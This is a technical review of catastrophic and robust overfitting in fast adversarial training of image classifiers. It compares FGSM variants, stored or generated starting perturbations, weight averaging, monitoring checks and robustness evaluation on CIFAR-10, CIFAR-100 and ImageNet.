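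It is hard to predict which runs will collapse. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with FGSM at ε = 4/255, whereas Huang and colleagues' FGSM run at the same ε ended with no robustness. Even adding extra measurement code can change which runs collapse, because it changes the random numbers used in training.

### A collapse measured batch by batch

Most training logs record robust accuracy once per epoch, which is too infrequent to show how a collapse develops. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and saved its weights as often as every 25 batches. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its detailed measurements come from at most three runs, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

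PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, measured once per epoch, fell from 45% to 0.5% without a reliable warning. More frequent measurements showed that the fall took about 75 batches. Pan measured the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine fell more slowly, from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the fall in accuracy.

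Accuracy on clean images did not reveal the overfitting. Over one interval of 100 batches, it rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%.

A weak multi-step attack was even more misleading. Once the cosine had decayed, accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, so anyone who tested only with that attack would have concluded that the network had become more robust, even though PGD-10 broke it. This is gradient masking, in which the shape of the loss surface steers gradient attacks away from perturbations that would succeed.

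Some images also lost their robustness earlier than the average indicated. Of the images that initially resisted PGD-10, 16% lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the typical image. These tended to be images the network had initially classified by a small margin.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had recorded a collapse in a similar way, with batches of 256 images. Accuracy against PGD-10 began to fall at about batch 140 and reached zero by batch 392. During the fall, FGSM perturbations became ineffective at every length. Later, shortened FGSM perturbations began to work again, and those cut to about a fifth of their full length were the most effective.

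The network had come to misclassify images close to the clean image while classifying those farther away correctly. An FGSM step always travels the full distance, so it lands beyond these errors and training never corrects them. Measurements by Wong and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. PGD changed most colour values by close to ±ε when attacking a robust network, but changed more of them by smaller amounts when attacking a collapsed one.

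### Loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere in the allowed box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point η in the box:

```
gradient alignment = average of cos( ∇x L(θ, x, y),  ∇x L(θ, x + η, y) )
```

In their FGSM run, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch of the collapse. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so the single-step attack had been almost as strong as the longer one.

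This shows that the two events coincide, but a smaller experiment gives better evidence of cause. They trained a network with one layer of four filters, and it also collapsed. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

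The same explanation would account for the benefit of a random start, which makes perturbations shorter on average. The formula for their typical size comes from Lemma 1 of the same paper, and deriving it for one colour value takes only a few steps. Suppose the value starts at a random point u between −ε and ε, and the attack raises it by α. It ends at v = u + α, or at ε if that would take it too far:

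```
average of v²  =  (1/2ε) · [ ∫ v² dv from α − ε to ε   +   α·ε² ]
               =  ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)
```

The term α·ε² comes from starting points so close to the edge that clipping stops the value at ε. For an image with d colour values, the average squared length is d times this result, and the average length is at most the square root of that average.

The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length. Compared with FGSM from zero, a random start reduces the average squared length by a third when α = ε, by 21% when α = 1.25ε, and not at all when α = 2ε, the step size at which Wong and colleagues' run collapsed.

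Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli got better results with longer perturbations. They kept the random start and a step of ε but left out the clipping. At ε = 8/255, this raises the typical size of a perturbation value from 6.5/255 to 9.2/255, more than the 8/255 of plain FGSM. Robust accuracy under PGD-50 rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and training worked up to ε = 11/255 instead of 8/255. Shorter perturbations therefore can't fully explain why random starts help. Noise may also help by smoothing the loss surface during training.

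### Weights that drift

Pan suggests that the weights drift away from the robust region because the training loss barely changes along the way, so nothing pulls them back. The evidence relies on a running average of the weights, which many training programs already keep:

```
w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w
```

Pan took twelve pairs of averaged and current weights from around a collapse and evaluated networks along the straight line between the weights in each pair. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along each line, but on the six lines from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value.

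These measurements may understate how much the collapse lowers the training loss, or miss the fall entirely, because the lines start from averaged weights, which usually have a lower loss than the current weights. A better test would compare the current weights just before the collapse with those just after.

Pan's training setup also used label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class to about 0.6 instead of 1. With ten classes, the smoothed loss is 2.3 for a network that guesses and can't fall much below 1.5 even for a perfect network. If the loss is 1.9, a 7.5% change is between a sixth and a fifth of that range, which is not negligible.

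Averaging the weights reduces and delays random drift but does not remove it. This is also a gap in Pan's theory, which holds that the running average stays robust because random drift cancels out when averaged. If T random steps of variance σ² move the weights an average squared distance of σ²T from their starting point, the mean of all the positions along the way is at an average squared distance of about σ²T/3. Both squared distances grow in proportion to T.

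In the saved benchmark runs, weight averaging often only delayed the collapse. Eleven CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. The averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of them and stayed robust to the end in the other seven. In all nine collapsed CIFAR-100 runs where the lag could be recovered, the averaged weights also collapsed, 1 to 29 epochs later.

### A shortcut through the perturbation

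An FGSM perturbation depends on the correct label, so its pattern could reveal that label. A network that learned to recognise the pattern could classify FGSM images correctly without becoming robust. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular answer whenever its input contains a trigger.

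One of their collapsed networks on CIFAR-100 supports this idea. It classified 47.4% of FGSM images correctly but only 39.4% of clean ones, so the attack raised its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that penalises perturbation patterns shared by images of the same class. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255, this stopped training with FGSM started from random noise from collapsing, and raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 14.8%.

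They also found that collapsed networks contained weights far larger or smaller than the average for their layer. A penalty on these outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs. The same penalty partly protected ordinary training from poisoned data, in which someone has added a pattern to each class so that the network learns the pattern instead of the objects. It raised accuracy on clean images from 17.5% to 86.7% with patterns of up to 4/255, but accuracy reached only 46.6% with patterns of up to 8/255.

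Other results fit the backdoor explanation less well. A trigger would have to differ between classes to reveal the label, but after the collapse, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely. In another comparison, perturbations within a class were less alike with FGSM training than with PGD training. The trigger may be too small a part of the perturbation to show up in these measurements, but direct evidence for a trigger is limited.

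### Forgetting features that classes share

Wei and colleagues offer an explanation that mainly concerns robust overfitting. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel detector raises the scores of both classes. This helps early in training because it separates them from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. Once the loss is low, the extra score for "truck" on an image of a car accounts for a larger share of the remaining loss. The network can then reduce the loss further by relying less on wheels, which makes it less robust on new images.

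To measure this, they calculated how much each internal feature contributed to each class's score on attacked images, then added up the similarities between classes. The total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 when the network was most robust, and fell to 9.0 by the end of training.

In one FGSM run, the total fell to 2.1 after a catastrophic collapse. This is weak evidence that forgetting shared features causes the collapse, because the low total may just reflect the loss of robustness. Networks trained only on clean images also had much lower totals than robust ones.

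### Where the explanations conflict

The same collapse could involve both a loss of local linearity, which concerns the gradient, and a shortcut, which concerns what the network has learned. A network that reacts to fine patterns in the perturbation will have gradients that change quickly inside the allowed box, as happened with the edge-detecting filter in the small network. The network could also lose shared features in either case.

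The explanations differ mainly on whether training pushes the network towards the collapse. In the backdoor explanation it does, because the shortcut lowers the training loss, whereas Pan describes a drift that the training loss hardly affects. FGSM accuracy doubled in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, which favours a push, since training optimises for correct answers on FGSM images. Pan also concludes that plain FGSM training drifts with a persistent bias, which is hard to reconcile with purely random drift. Random drift might still start the process by weakening the attack, after which the change would lower the training loss.

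The explanations also differ on where the network is damaged. Zhao and colleagues suspect a limited set of outlying weights. When Pan restored the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most, PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This suggests more widespread damage, although an array can change a lot without containing unusual individual weights.

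A successful remedy is only weak evidence for any one explanation of the collapse, because penalties on gradients, on shared perturbation patterns and on outlying weights have each prevented it in at least some experiments.

### A monitoring procedure

The experiments support a simple check at the end of every epoch. The thresholds below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

```
before training:
    set aside 1,000 images and fix the random starts of the test attack
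after every epoch, measure:
    p = PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images
    f = FGSM accuracy on the held-out images
    c = clean accuracy on the held-out images
    q = PGD-10 accuracy on one batch of training images
if p is the highest so far:                 save the weights
if p is over 8 points below its highest:    stop, and return to the saved weights
```

The procedure uses the held-out images to choose the weights, so they need to be separate from the test images used for the final evaluation. Using the same images and random starts in every epoch removes much of the noise from the comparison. With 1,000 images and an accuracy of 45%, the standard error of a single measurement is about 1.6 percentage points. With a batch of 128, it is 4.4 points, so q can distinguish "near zero" from "normal" but can't reliably detect small changes.

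Pan based the 8-point limit on experience with one training method. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, PGD-10 accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its highest value, while the first bad epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. Other datasets and methods need their own limit, set a little above the largest dip in a healthy run. The exact limit matters little if the program just stops and restores saved weights, because a late alarm wastes only an epoch or two of training.

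The other measurements help to identify the problem:

| Measurement | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| p and q fall sharply, f rises | Catastrophic overfitting | Return to the saved weights and change the attack |
| p falls slowly, q keeps rising | Robust overfitting | Stop, or finish and keep the saved weights |
| f is higher than c | The perturbation reveals the label | Treat as catastrophic overfitting |
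| c is much higher than in earlier healthy runs | A collapse that PGD-10 may have missed | Test with a longer attack |

A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy does not by itself justify stopping, since Pan found 15-point gaps in healthy runs. PGD-10 is preferable to a shorter attack because gradient masking can make a model look robust under PGD-3 when it is not. Wong and colleagues successfully used a faster check, PGD-5 on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch, but a longer attack leaves more margin for error.

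Testing 1,000 images with PGD-10 takes about 10,000 attack passes, one per image per step. An epoch of FGSM training on 49,000 images takes 98,000 passes, so the check adds about 10%. For PGD-10 training, it adds about 2%. Testing 500 images would halve the number of passes but raise the standard error to 2.2 points.

A check every 50 batches could catch the decay in the cosine before robustness falls. If the decay lasts 200 to 300 batches, this would give four to six measurements. Running PGD-10 on one batch at each check adds another 10% to the compute for FGSM training. Measuring gradient alignment takes less compute, only one or two extra passes, but no experiment described here has tested it as an alarm at this frequency. Pan had to smooth the cosine to see the trend, so an alarm should trigger only after several low values in a row.

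No single check detects every case of overfitting. One of Pan's collapsed networks still had 59.2% PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images and a healthy cosine of 0.85, but only 25.6% accuracy on test images under PGD-50. Its clean accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 79% to 81% in healthy runs of the same method. The procedure includes c because of this difference. The final network still needs a separate evaluation with stronger attacks.

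A program that uses warm starts should save the perturbations with the weights. Otherwise, restoring earlier weights would combine a robust network with perturbations computed for a collapsed one.

### Remedies and their costs

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, but it often ends a run before the learning rate has fallen far enough for the network to reach its best accuracy. Wong and colleagues' early-stopped FGSM run from a zero start was about seven points less robust than their best full FGSM run, and its accuracy on clean images was 71.1% instead of 83.8%. The shortfall is larger at larger ε. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion obtained 22.2% robust accuracy with early stopping and a random start, compared with 30.7% from PGD-10 training.

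Li and colleagues proposed continuing the run instead, switching to PGD after a collapse and back to FGSM once the network recovers. Zhao and colleagues restored robustness with an epoch of training on clean images. They warn that the collapse tends to return, although their three runs that retrained all the weights finished without collapsing again.

Early stopping counters robust overfitting with almost no extra work. Keeping the best version of Wei and colleagues' network preserves the 5.3 points it later lost, and stopping training at that point would save nearly half the epochs. Training on softer labels from a second network can also reduce robust overfitting, but it requires training that network first.

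#### GradAlign

GradAlign adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment to the training loss, which keeps the loss surface close to linear inside the allowed box. Minimising the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, so training takes about three times as long as with FGSM. If FGSM training takes two passes per batch, GradAlign takes the equivalent of about six, the same as PGD-5, so it is worth comparing GradAlign with PGD-5 as well as with FGSM.

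Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran GradAlign on CIFAR-10 five times at each ε they tested up to 16/255 and reported no collapse. They also reported none in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. However, all three GradAlign runs by Zhao and colleagues collapsed at 16/255. Different training schedules or penalty weights could explain the conflicting results, but GradAlign runs still need monitoring.

#### N-FGSM

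*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge Aranda, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) introduced N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise to the image before the FGSM step and does not clip the result to the allowed box. It needs no extra passes. If the noise ranges from −2ε to 2ε and the step is ε, a perturbation value has a typical size of √(4/3 + 1)·ε, or 12.2 levels at ε = 8. This is further evidence that shorter perturbations are not essential.

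The network trains on perturbations larger than those it has to resist, which may lower its accuracy on clean images. The user also has to choose how much noise to add.

Pan lists accuracies under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 from a benchmark that Pan co-wrote, along with new results for the method described below:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from random noise | 43.1% | 21.4% |
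| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% |
| Pan's method with weight resets | 50.5% | 27.2% |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% |

N-FGSM comes within about half a point of GradAlign without the extra computation, so it is the better first choice for single-step training. Averaging the weights added about six points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, more than the gap between most of the other methods. A comparison between single-step and PGD training can therefore depend more on whether the weights were averaged than on the attack.

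#### Resetting the weights to their running average

Pan's remedy replaces the current weights with their running average when PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. The program waits at least three epochs between resets and makes at most five.

The reset has to happen quickly because the average gradually absorbs the collapsed weights. After 100 updates, new weights make up about 5% of the average. With batches of 128 images, they make up about 17% after one epoch and 32% after two. One run with an 8-point limit reached a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%. Another run, with a 10-point limit, made its first reset an epoch later and ended at 7.9%.

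The reset takes almost no time, but Pan combined it with a slower training method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, which requires a third forward pass. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest fast methods that use only two passes, and about two hours for PGD. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, while none of four collapsed with resets available, and only one of those needed a reset. Four runs are too few to establish reliability, since a method that collapses half the time would still complete four runs without collapsing about 6% of the time.

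Resets did little for plain FGSM training because the running average of the weights was losing robustness too. Final AutoAttack accuracy was 38.3% with resets, compared with 37.3% for FGSM in the benchmark. Before adding resets to another method, a practitioner should test the averaged weights with PGD-10 during a collapse. If the network uses batch normalisation, the practitioner must recalculate its statistics before this test, or the averaged network will perform no better than chance.

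## Starting single-step attacks from stored perturbations

A better starting point for the step can also keep single-step training from collapsing. In prior-guided initialisation (FGSM-PGI), Jia and colleagues start each FGSM step from a perturbation found earlier in training. Their comparison of matched and unmatched starts tested these starting points without the penalty that the full method adds to the training loss. That penalty accounts for more of the improvement than the stored perturbations do.

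### Why a second attack step suggested a better start

Jia and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs and recorded how often the training attack succeeded. With FGSM from a zero start, the success rate dropped sharply at about epoch 20, and robust accuracy collapsed with it. With FGSM from random noise, this happened at about epoch 74, while training with PGD-2 never collapsed.

The second step of PGD-2 is an FGSM step that starts from the result of the first. Jia and colleagues therefore reasoned that an adversarial starting point might be enough to prevent the collapse. A perturbation left over from earlier training would provide one without an extra attack pass.

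The observation is only suggestive. When a network learns to resist FGSM but not PGD, the success rate of FGSM has to fall, so the fall may be part of the collapse and not its cause. PGD-2 also usually takes shorter steps than FGSM. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, used PGD-2 with steps of ε/2. The timing of the collapse varies too. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), random-start FGSM collapsed at epoch 91 with the same dataset and ε.

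### Three ways to store a starting point

Write s for the sign of the loss gradient, measured at the image plus its starting perturbation. The three variants then differ in where the starting perturbation comes from and what the program saves for next time:

```
previous batch:   δ = clip( δ_b + α·s, −ε, ε )      then  δ_b ← δ

previous epoch:   δ = clip( δ_i + α·s, −ε, ε )      then  δ_i ← δ

momentum:         δ = clip( η_i + α·s, −ε, ε )      then  m_i ← μ·m_i + s

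η_i ← clip( η_i + α·sign(m_i), −ε, ε )
```

The subscript b stands for a position in the batch and i for a particular training image. In all three variants, the network trains on x + δ. The momentum variant keeps two arrays for each image: the next starting perturbation, η, and a running total of past gradient signs, m. It therefore needs twice as much storage as the previous-epoch variant, for a total of 1.23 GB on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 TB on ImageNet.

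Jia and colleagues used only the previous-batch variant on ImageNet because the other two needed too much memory.

The momentum variant is meant to use information from every earlier epoch, but with the published settings its formulas give the same result as the previous-epoch variant. Jia and colleagues set μ to 0.3. Each visit adds +1 or −1 to m, and the older contributions shrink to 0.3, 0.09, 0.027 and so on. Their sum stays below 0.43 in magnitude, so they cannot outweigh the newest sign, and sign(m) equals s and η equals δ. The momentum can change the starting point only if μ is above 0.5 or the new gradient is exactly zero. Any difference between the two variants' results must therefore come from chance or from code that departs from the formulas, for example by accumulating gradients instead of their signs.

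Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge*, later objected that momentum also accumulates gradients from weak attacks. They multiply s by a weight Γ before adding it to m:

```
Γ = 1 − (accuracy on attacked images) / (accuracy on clean images)
```

If μ is still 0.3, this can change the starting point only when Γ falls below about 43% of its earlier values. A fall that large is likely only when the attack suddenly stops working, so the weighting would act mainly as protection during a collapse.

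### The penalty on changes during the step

FGSM-PGI trains on the attacked image and also penalises the network for giving different outputs at the two ends of the attack step. With δ₀ for the starting perturbation and f for the network's outputs, the loss is:

```
L(θ, x + δ, y)  +  λ · ‖ f(x + δ) − f(x + δ₀) ‖²        with λ = 10
```

The aim is to make the network's outputs change smoothly around each image, so that neither the old nor the new perturbation fools it.

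The size of the change the penalty measures depends on where the attack starts. With a step size ε of 8 levels, a step from uniform noise moves each colour value by 6 levels on average. If the attack starts from the previous epoch's perturbation, a value already at the edge of the allowed range stays there unless its gradient has changed sign. When one gradient sign in ten changes between epochs, the average movement is only about 1.5 levels. Starting from the stored perturbation therefore applies the penalty mainly to values whose gradient sign has recently changed.

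### What the proposition bounds

Jia and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for stored starts. Their proposition bounds the average length of the final perturbation, where length is the square root of the sum of squared changes. For an image with d colour values, the two bounds they compare are:

```
stored start:   ε / √d
random start:   ε · √(d/3)
```

They treat a shorter perturbation as a sign that the attack is closer to a local optimum, and conclude that an attack gets there faster when it starts from a stored perturbation.

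For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 and ε at 8 levels, the bound on the perturbation's length is 256 levels for a random start and 0.14 for a stored start. Changing one colour value by a single level gives a length of 1, so the second bound cannot hold for perturbations that fool a network.

The bound is so small because the proposition assumes that the final perturbation lies within a distance ε of the starting one. But an FGSM step of size ε can move all 3,072 values by ε, which is a distance of about 55ε. Even under the assumption, a starting perturbation of length 55ε would lead to a final one of at least 54ε. The proof in Jia and colleagues' supplement also gives a weaker bound than ε/√d. It bounds the average squared size of each value by ε²/d, which adds up to ε² over d values, so the length can be up to ε.

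In practice, matched starts probably produce longer perturbations than random noise. If a share q of the gradient signs changes between epochs, a share q/(1 + q) of the values ends at zero and the rest end at ±ε, which gives:

```
typical size of a perturbation value = ε / √(1 + q)
```

At q = 0.1 this is 7.6 levels, compared with 6.5 from random noise with the same step. The calculation assumes that the stored perturbation is aligned with the image. The greater length needn't be a disadvantage, since N-FGSM also works with longer perturbations, but it is the opposite of what the proposition implies.

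### Separating the stored start from the penalty

The ablation experiment is more informative than the theory. Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from each starting point, with and without the penalty. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the best checkpoint, chosen by PGD-10 accuracy, and for the last one:

| Starting point | No penalty, best | No penalty, last | Penalty, best | Penalty, last |
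|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 37.07% | 0.00% | 46.80% | 46.80% |
| Previous batch | 43.30% | 42.08% | 47.47% | 47.17% |
| Previous epoch | 43.39% | 42.84% | 47.94% | 46.83% |
| Momentum | 43.99% | 43.26% | 49.00% | 49.00% |

Either change alone prevented the collapse. Adding the penalty to random-noise starts raised the best result by 9.7 points, which is between 82% and 94% of the improvement from using both. With the penalty, stored starts were only 0.7 to 2.2 points better than noise at the best checkpoint. At the last checkpoint, the previous-epoch start had no advantage over noise, and its accuracy on clean images was 81.3%, compared with 84.4% for noise.

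The momentum variant led the previous-epoch variant by 1.1 points at the best checkpoint and 2.2 at the last. If the code follows the published formulas, the two methods are identical and this lead is due to chance. Differences of a point or two between the other variants would also mean little. Jia and colleagues did not report results over several seeds, which would have helped show whether the differences were due to chance.

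The penalty also accounts for most of the extra training time. Training took 51 minutes with random noise or a stored start, and 73 minutes with the penalty, which requires computing weight gradients at the starting point too. The full method takes about as long as PGD-2, which took 77 minutes in the 2021 experiments by Jia and colleagues and reached 44.5% accuracy. A stored start without the penalty came within about a point of PGD-2's accuracy in two-thirds of the time. PGD-10 training took 3.6 times as long as the full method and reached about the same accuracy.

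The random-noise baseline is unusually weak in the ablation. It collapsed at about epoch 74, before the first learning rate cut at epoch 100, so even its best checkpoint came from a network that had never trained at a low learning rate. With a cyclic learning rate and only 30 epochs, random noise reached 42.9% in 15 minutes without collapsing. FGSM-PGI reached 46.7% in 22 minutes, and PGD-10 reached 46.8% in 71 minutes. In this fairer comparison, FGSM-PGI improves on random noise by 3.8 points instead of 10 to 12.

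Weight averaging further reduces the value of stored starts. Jia and colleagues (2023) average the weights during training and give less influence to weights from periods when the attack is too easy to resist. With this averaging, starting from random noise reached 46.6% accuracy under AutoAttack without a penalty or stored perturbations, while a weighted-momentum start reached 46.1% in the same time. The weighted-momentum start was more accurate on clean images, at 84.1% compared with 79.4%, so stored starts may still offer a better balance between clean and robust accuracy.

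On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues tested the previous-batch start together with the penalty. Accuracy under PGD-50 was:

| ε | Random noise | Previous batch with penalty | Free training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 48.67% | 49.10% | 48.28% |
| 4/255 | 32.66% | 34.93% | 33.08% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 14.33% | 12.92% |
| Training time | 44.5 hours | 63.7 hours | 127.7 hours |

The method helped most at the largest ε, where training with random-noise starts collapsed. But these runs don't show whether the penalty or the stored perturbation was responsible, and Jia and colleagues did not test the resulting models with AutoAttack.

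### Can the penalty teach gradient masking?

A network can lower the penalty by becoming less sensitive to every perturbation in the threat model, which is the aim. It can also lower the penalty through gradient masking, where it becomes flat only along the step that the training attack takes and remains sensitive in other directions.

Pan's method measures its penalty from the clean image. Pan argues that measuring the change from the attack's starting point instead makes the penalty self-referential, because the network is rewarded for flattening the same gradient that the attack follows. Pan reports that this feedback produced gradient masking and destroyed the network's robustness.

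The detailed results give only mixed support. One run with the penalty measured from the starting point reached 49.85% under AutoAttack, with no sign of collapse. Three runs with stronger penalties and no clean-image pass ended between 5% and 8%, and these may be the failures Pan means. If so, the strength of the penalty could matter as much as where it is measured from.

Pan's setup also differs from FGSM-PGI in ways that could make masking more likely. Its attack starts from fresh noise of ±ε/2. Its classification loss uses the clean image, so the network learns robustness only through the penalties, and nothing else in the loss corrects it if they stop measuring real sensitivity. FGSM-PGI trains the network to classify the attacked image, although this offers less protection if the attack has become weak.

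The original FGSM-PGI results contain some signs of masking. The previous-epoch network was 2.6 points more accurate under PGD-50 than under AutoAttack without the penalty, and 5.3 points more accurate with it. The gap was 3.8 points for random noise with the penalty and 3.9 for PGD-10 training. Between the best and last checkpoints of the penalised previous-epoch run, PGD-50 accuracy rose by 0.4 points while AutoAttack accuracy fell by 1.1.

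On WideResNet-34-10, a larger network, FGSM-PGI scored 1.5 points higher than PGD-10 training under the PGD-50 attack but 1.6 points lower under AutoAttack.

A larger gap does not prove masking, because AutoAttack also maximises a different loss from PGD. The penalty did bring real gains, though the evidence suggests that PGD overstates them. About 60% of the PGD-50 improvement for the previous-epoch start remained under AutoAttack, and FGSM-PGI reached 49.9% in a later benchmark. It is safer to tune λ with AutoAttack or a similarly varied test, since PGD accuracy could keep rising after real robustness has started to fall.

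### Learning to generate the starting point

A small network can generate starting perturbations, so that the program doesn't have to store one for each image. The 2021 method by Jia and colleagues, FGSM-SDI, trains such a generator alongside the classifier. Its inputs are the clean image and the sign of the loss gradient there:

```
s = sign( ∇x L(θ, x, y) )
η = ε · g(x, s)
δ = clip( η + α · sign( ∇x L(θ, x + η, y) ), −ε, ε )
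```

The generator g outputs values between −1 and 1, which the factor ε scales to the allowed range. Training adjusts the generator to raise the classifier's loss and the classifier to lower it. The generator therefore retains information from earlier attacks in its weights instead of in a list of perturbations.

The generator in FGSM-SDI has only three layers, with roughly 80,000 weights if its middle block contains two convolutions. It takes up about 0.3 MB regardless of the number of training images. It can also be more up to date than a stored perturbation. FGSM-SDI updates the generator every 20 batches, while a CIFAR-10 perturbation is about 391 batches old when its image is next used. Updating the generator more often took longer and, surprisingly, gave lower robust accuracy.

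The disadvantage is the second attack pass, which the generator needs for its gradient input. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-SDI took 83 minutes and reached 48.5% under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and 47.9% at the last. An experiment with different inputs showed that the gradient is essential:

| Generator input | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 36.72% | 0.00% |
| Gradient sign only | 44.26% | 44.26% |
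| Both | 48.52% | 47.91% |

Given only the gradient, the generator did about as well as PGD-2, which also uses two gradients. Adding the image as an input gave another four points. Jia and colleagues attribute this to more varied starting points, whereas the first step of PGD-2 follows a fixed rule.

FGSM-SDI beat PGD-4, which took 119 minutes and reached 45.1%. This comparison may favour the generator, because PGD-2 and PGD-4 used steps of ε/2 and ε/4, which could cover a total distance of only ε. That is enough to go from zero to an edge of the allowed range, but not to cross it. Testing PGD with longer steps would show how much of the advantage comes from learning the starting point.

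FGSM-SDI and FGSM-PGI perform similarly overall. FGSM-PGI was half a point better and ten minutes faster with ResNet-18, while FGSM-SDI was about a point better with WideResNet-34-10. FGSM-SDI is more practical when the perturbations don't fit in memory and there is enough compute for a second attack pass.

### Sharing one perturbation among many images

Pan, Li and Yao (2024), in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, reduce storage by letting many images share a starting perturbation. Random crops and flips change an image from epoch to epoch, so a stored perturbation has to work for many versions of it. They therefore consider it already a universal perturbation for that image and its variations, and suggest it might work for other images too.

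This would help explain why matched starts did barely better than unmatched ones. The argument is weaker for ATTA, which moves each perturbation with its image, although the perturbation still has to work on different crops.

Pan and colleagues tried a single universal perturbation, one perturbation per class, and perturbations based on image features. The universal perturbation takes up 12 KB on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 MB on ImageNet. Storing one per class takes 0.12 MB on CIFAR-10 and about 600 MB on ImageNet, less than a thousandth of the memory needed for one per image. They report a better balance of robustness, computation and memory on three datasets. In a later benchmark, all three came within half a point of FGSM-PGI on CIFAR-10.

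Perturbations shared by a class depend on the correct label, so they might encourage the kind of shortcut that Zhao and colleagues describe. However, their work does not show that starting attacks from these perturbations causes it.

It remains unclear what makes a good starting point. Jia and colleagues emphasise the strength of the resulting attack, while Gui and colleagues describe both the momentum variant and FGSM-SDI as ways to make perturbations more diverse. Diversity probably doesn't explain why the momentum variant works, because reusing an image's own perturbation should make its attacks less varied than starting from fresh noise would. But strength alone doesn't explain why a perturbation made for a different image works almost as well.

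### Setting the step size for each image

A stored perturbation matters less when the attack step is large enough to overwrite it. ATAS, the variant of ATTA-1 that Huang and colleagues developed, adjusts the step size for each image according to how steep the loss is there:

```
v_i ← β·v_i + (1 − β) · ‖ ∇x L(θ, x_i + δ_i, y_i) ‖²
α_i = γ / ( c + √v_i )
```

The running average v makes the step size less sensitive to one unusual gradient. The step is shorter where gradients are larger. The constant c limits the step to γ/c so that a tiny gradient doesn't produce a very large one.

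Like ATTA-1, ATAS uses warm starts, and it starts each image's first attack from uniform noise. It computes both the step size and the direction from the same gradient, so the attack still needs only one pass. The extra storage is one number per image, or 0.2 MB for CIFAR-10.

Huang and colleagues set γ/c to 16/255. At ε = 8/255, the perturbation of an image with almost no gradient can then cross the whole allowed range in one step, so its stored value has little effect on where the attack ends. The step falls to 8/255 when √v equals c, and to 4/255, the fixed step they used for ATTA-1, when √v is three times c. Images with steep losses therefore depend most on their stored perturbations, and errors in those perturbations take longest to correct.

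The running average also makes the first steps longer, because v starts at zero. If β were 0.9 and an image's gradients stayed the same length, √v would be 32% of its long-run value at the first visit and 81% at the tenth. The longest steps would then come early in training, when stored perturbations go stale fastest. Huang and colleagues report that ATAS is not sensitive to its settings. However, measuring how much of its performance depends on the stored perturbations would require a run with the same step sizes and fresh random starts.

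## Testing the result and comparing methods on equal terms

To find out what stored perturbations contribute, a practitioner has to train networks with and without them under otherwise identical conditions, then test the networks with the same strong attack. The attack used in training is unsuitable for this test because a real attacker doesn't start from the stored perturbations.

### Why the training attack is a poor test

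Training stores perturbations only for the training images. An attacker uses a new image, which has no stored perturbation, so the attack has to start cold. The attacker can also take hundreds of steps and try many starting points.

Running the training attack on training images, starting from their stored perturbations, only tests the network against perturbations much like those it has already trained on, and leaves other peaks in the loss untested. Running the same attack on test images from a cold start is too weak a test if the attack takes only one small step, as ATTA-1 does. Either test can show high robust accuracy for a network that a longer attack would break.

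*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends a diverse set of attacks, especially if the network trained on only one.

### The order of the tests

1. Choose the final weights using held-out images, then measure clean accuracy on the test images.
2. Run PGD-50 on each test image from ten random starting points. Count an image as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly after all ten attacks.
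3. Double the number of steps. If accuracy falls noticeably, keep doubling until it levels off, and try other step sizes.
4. Run AutoAttack with the same ε.
5. Check for gradient masking.

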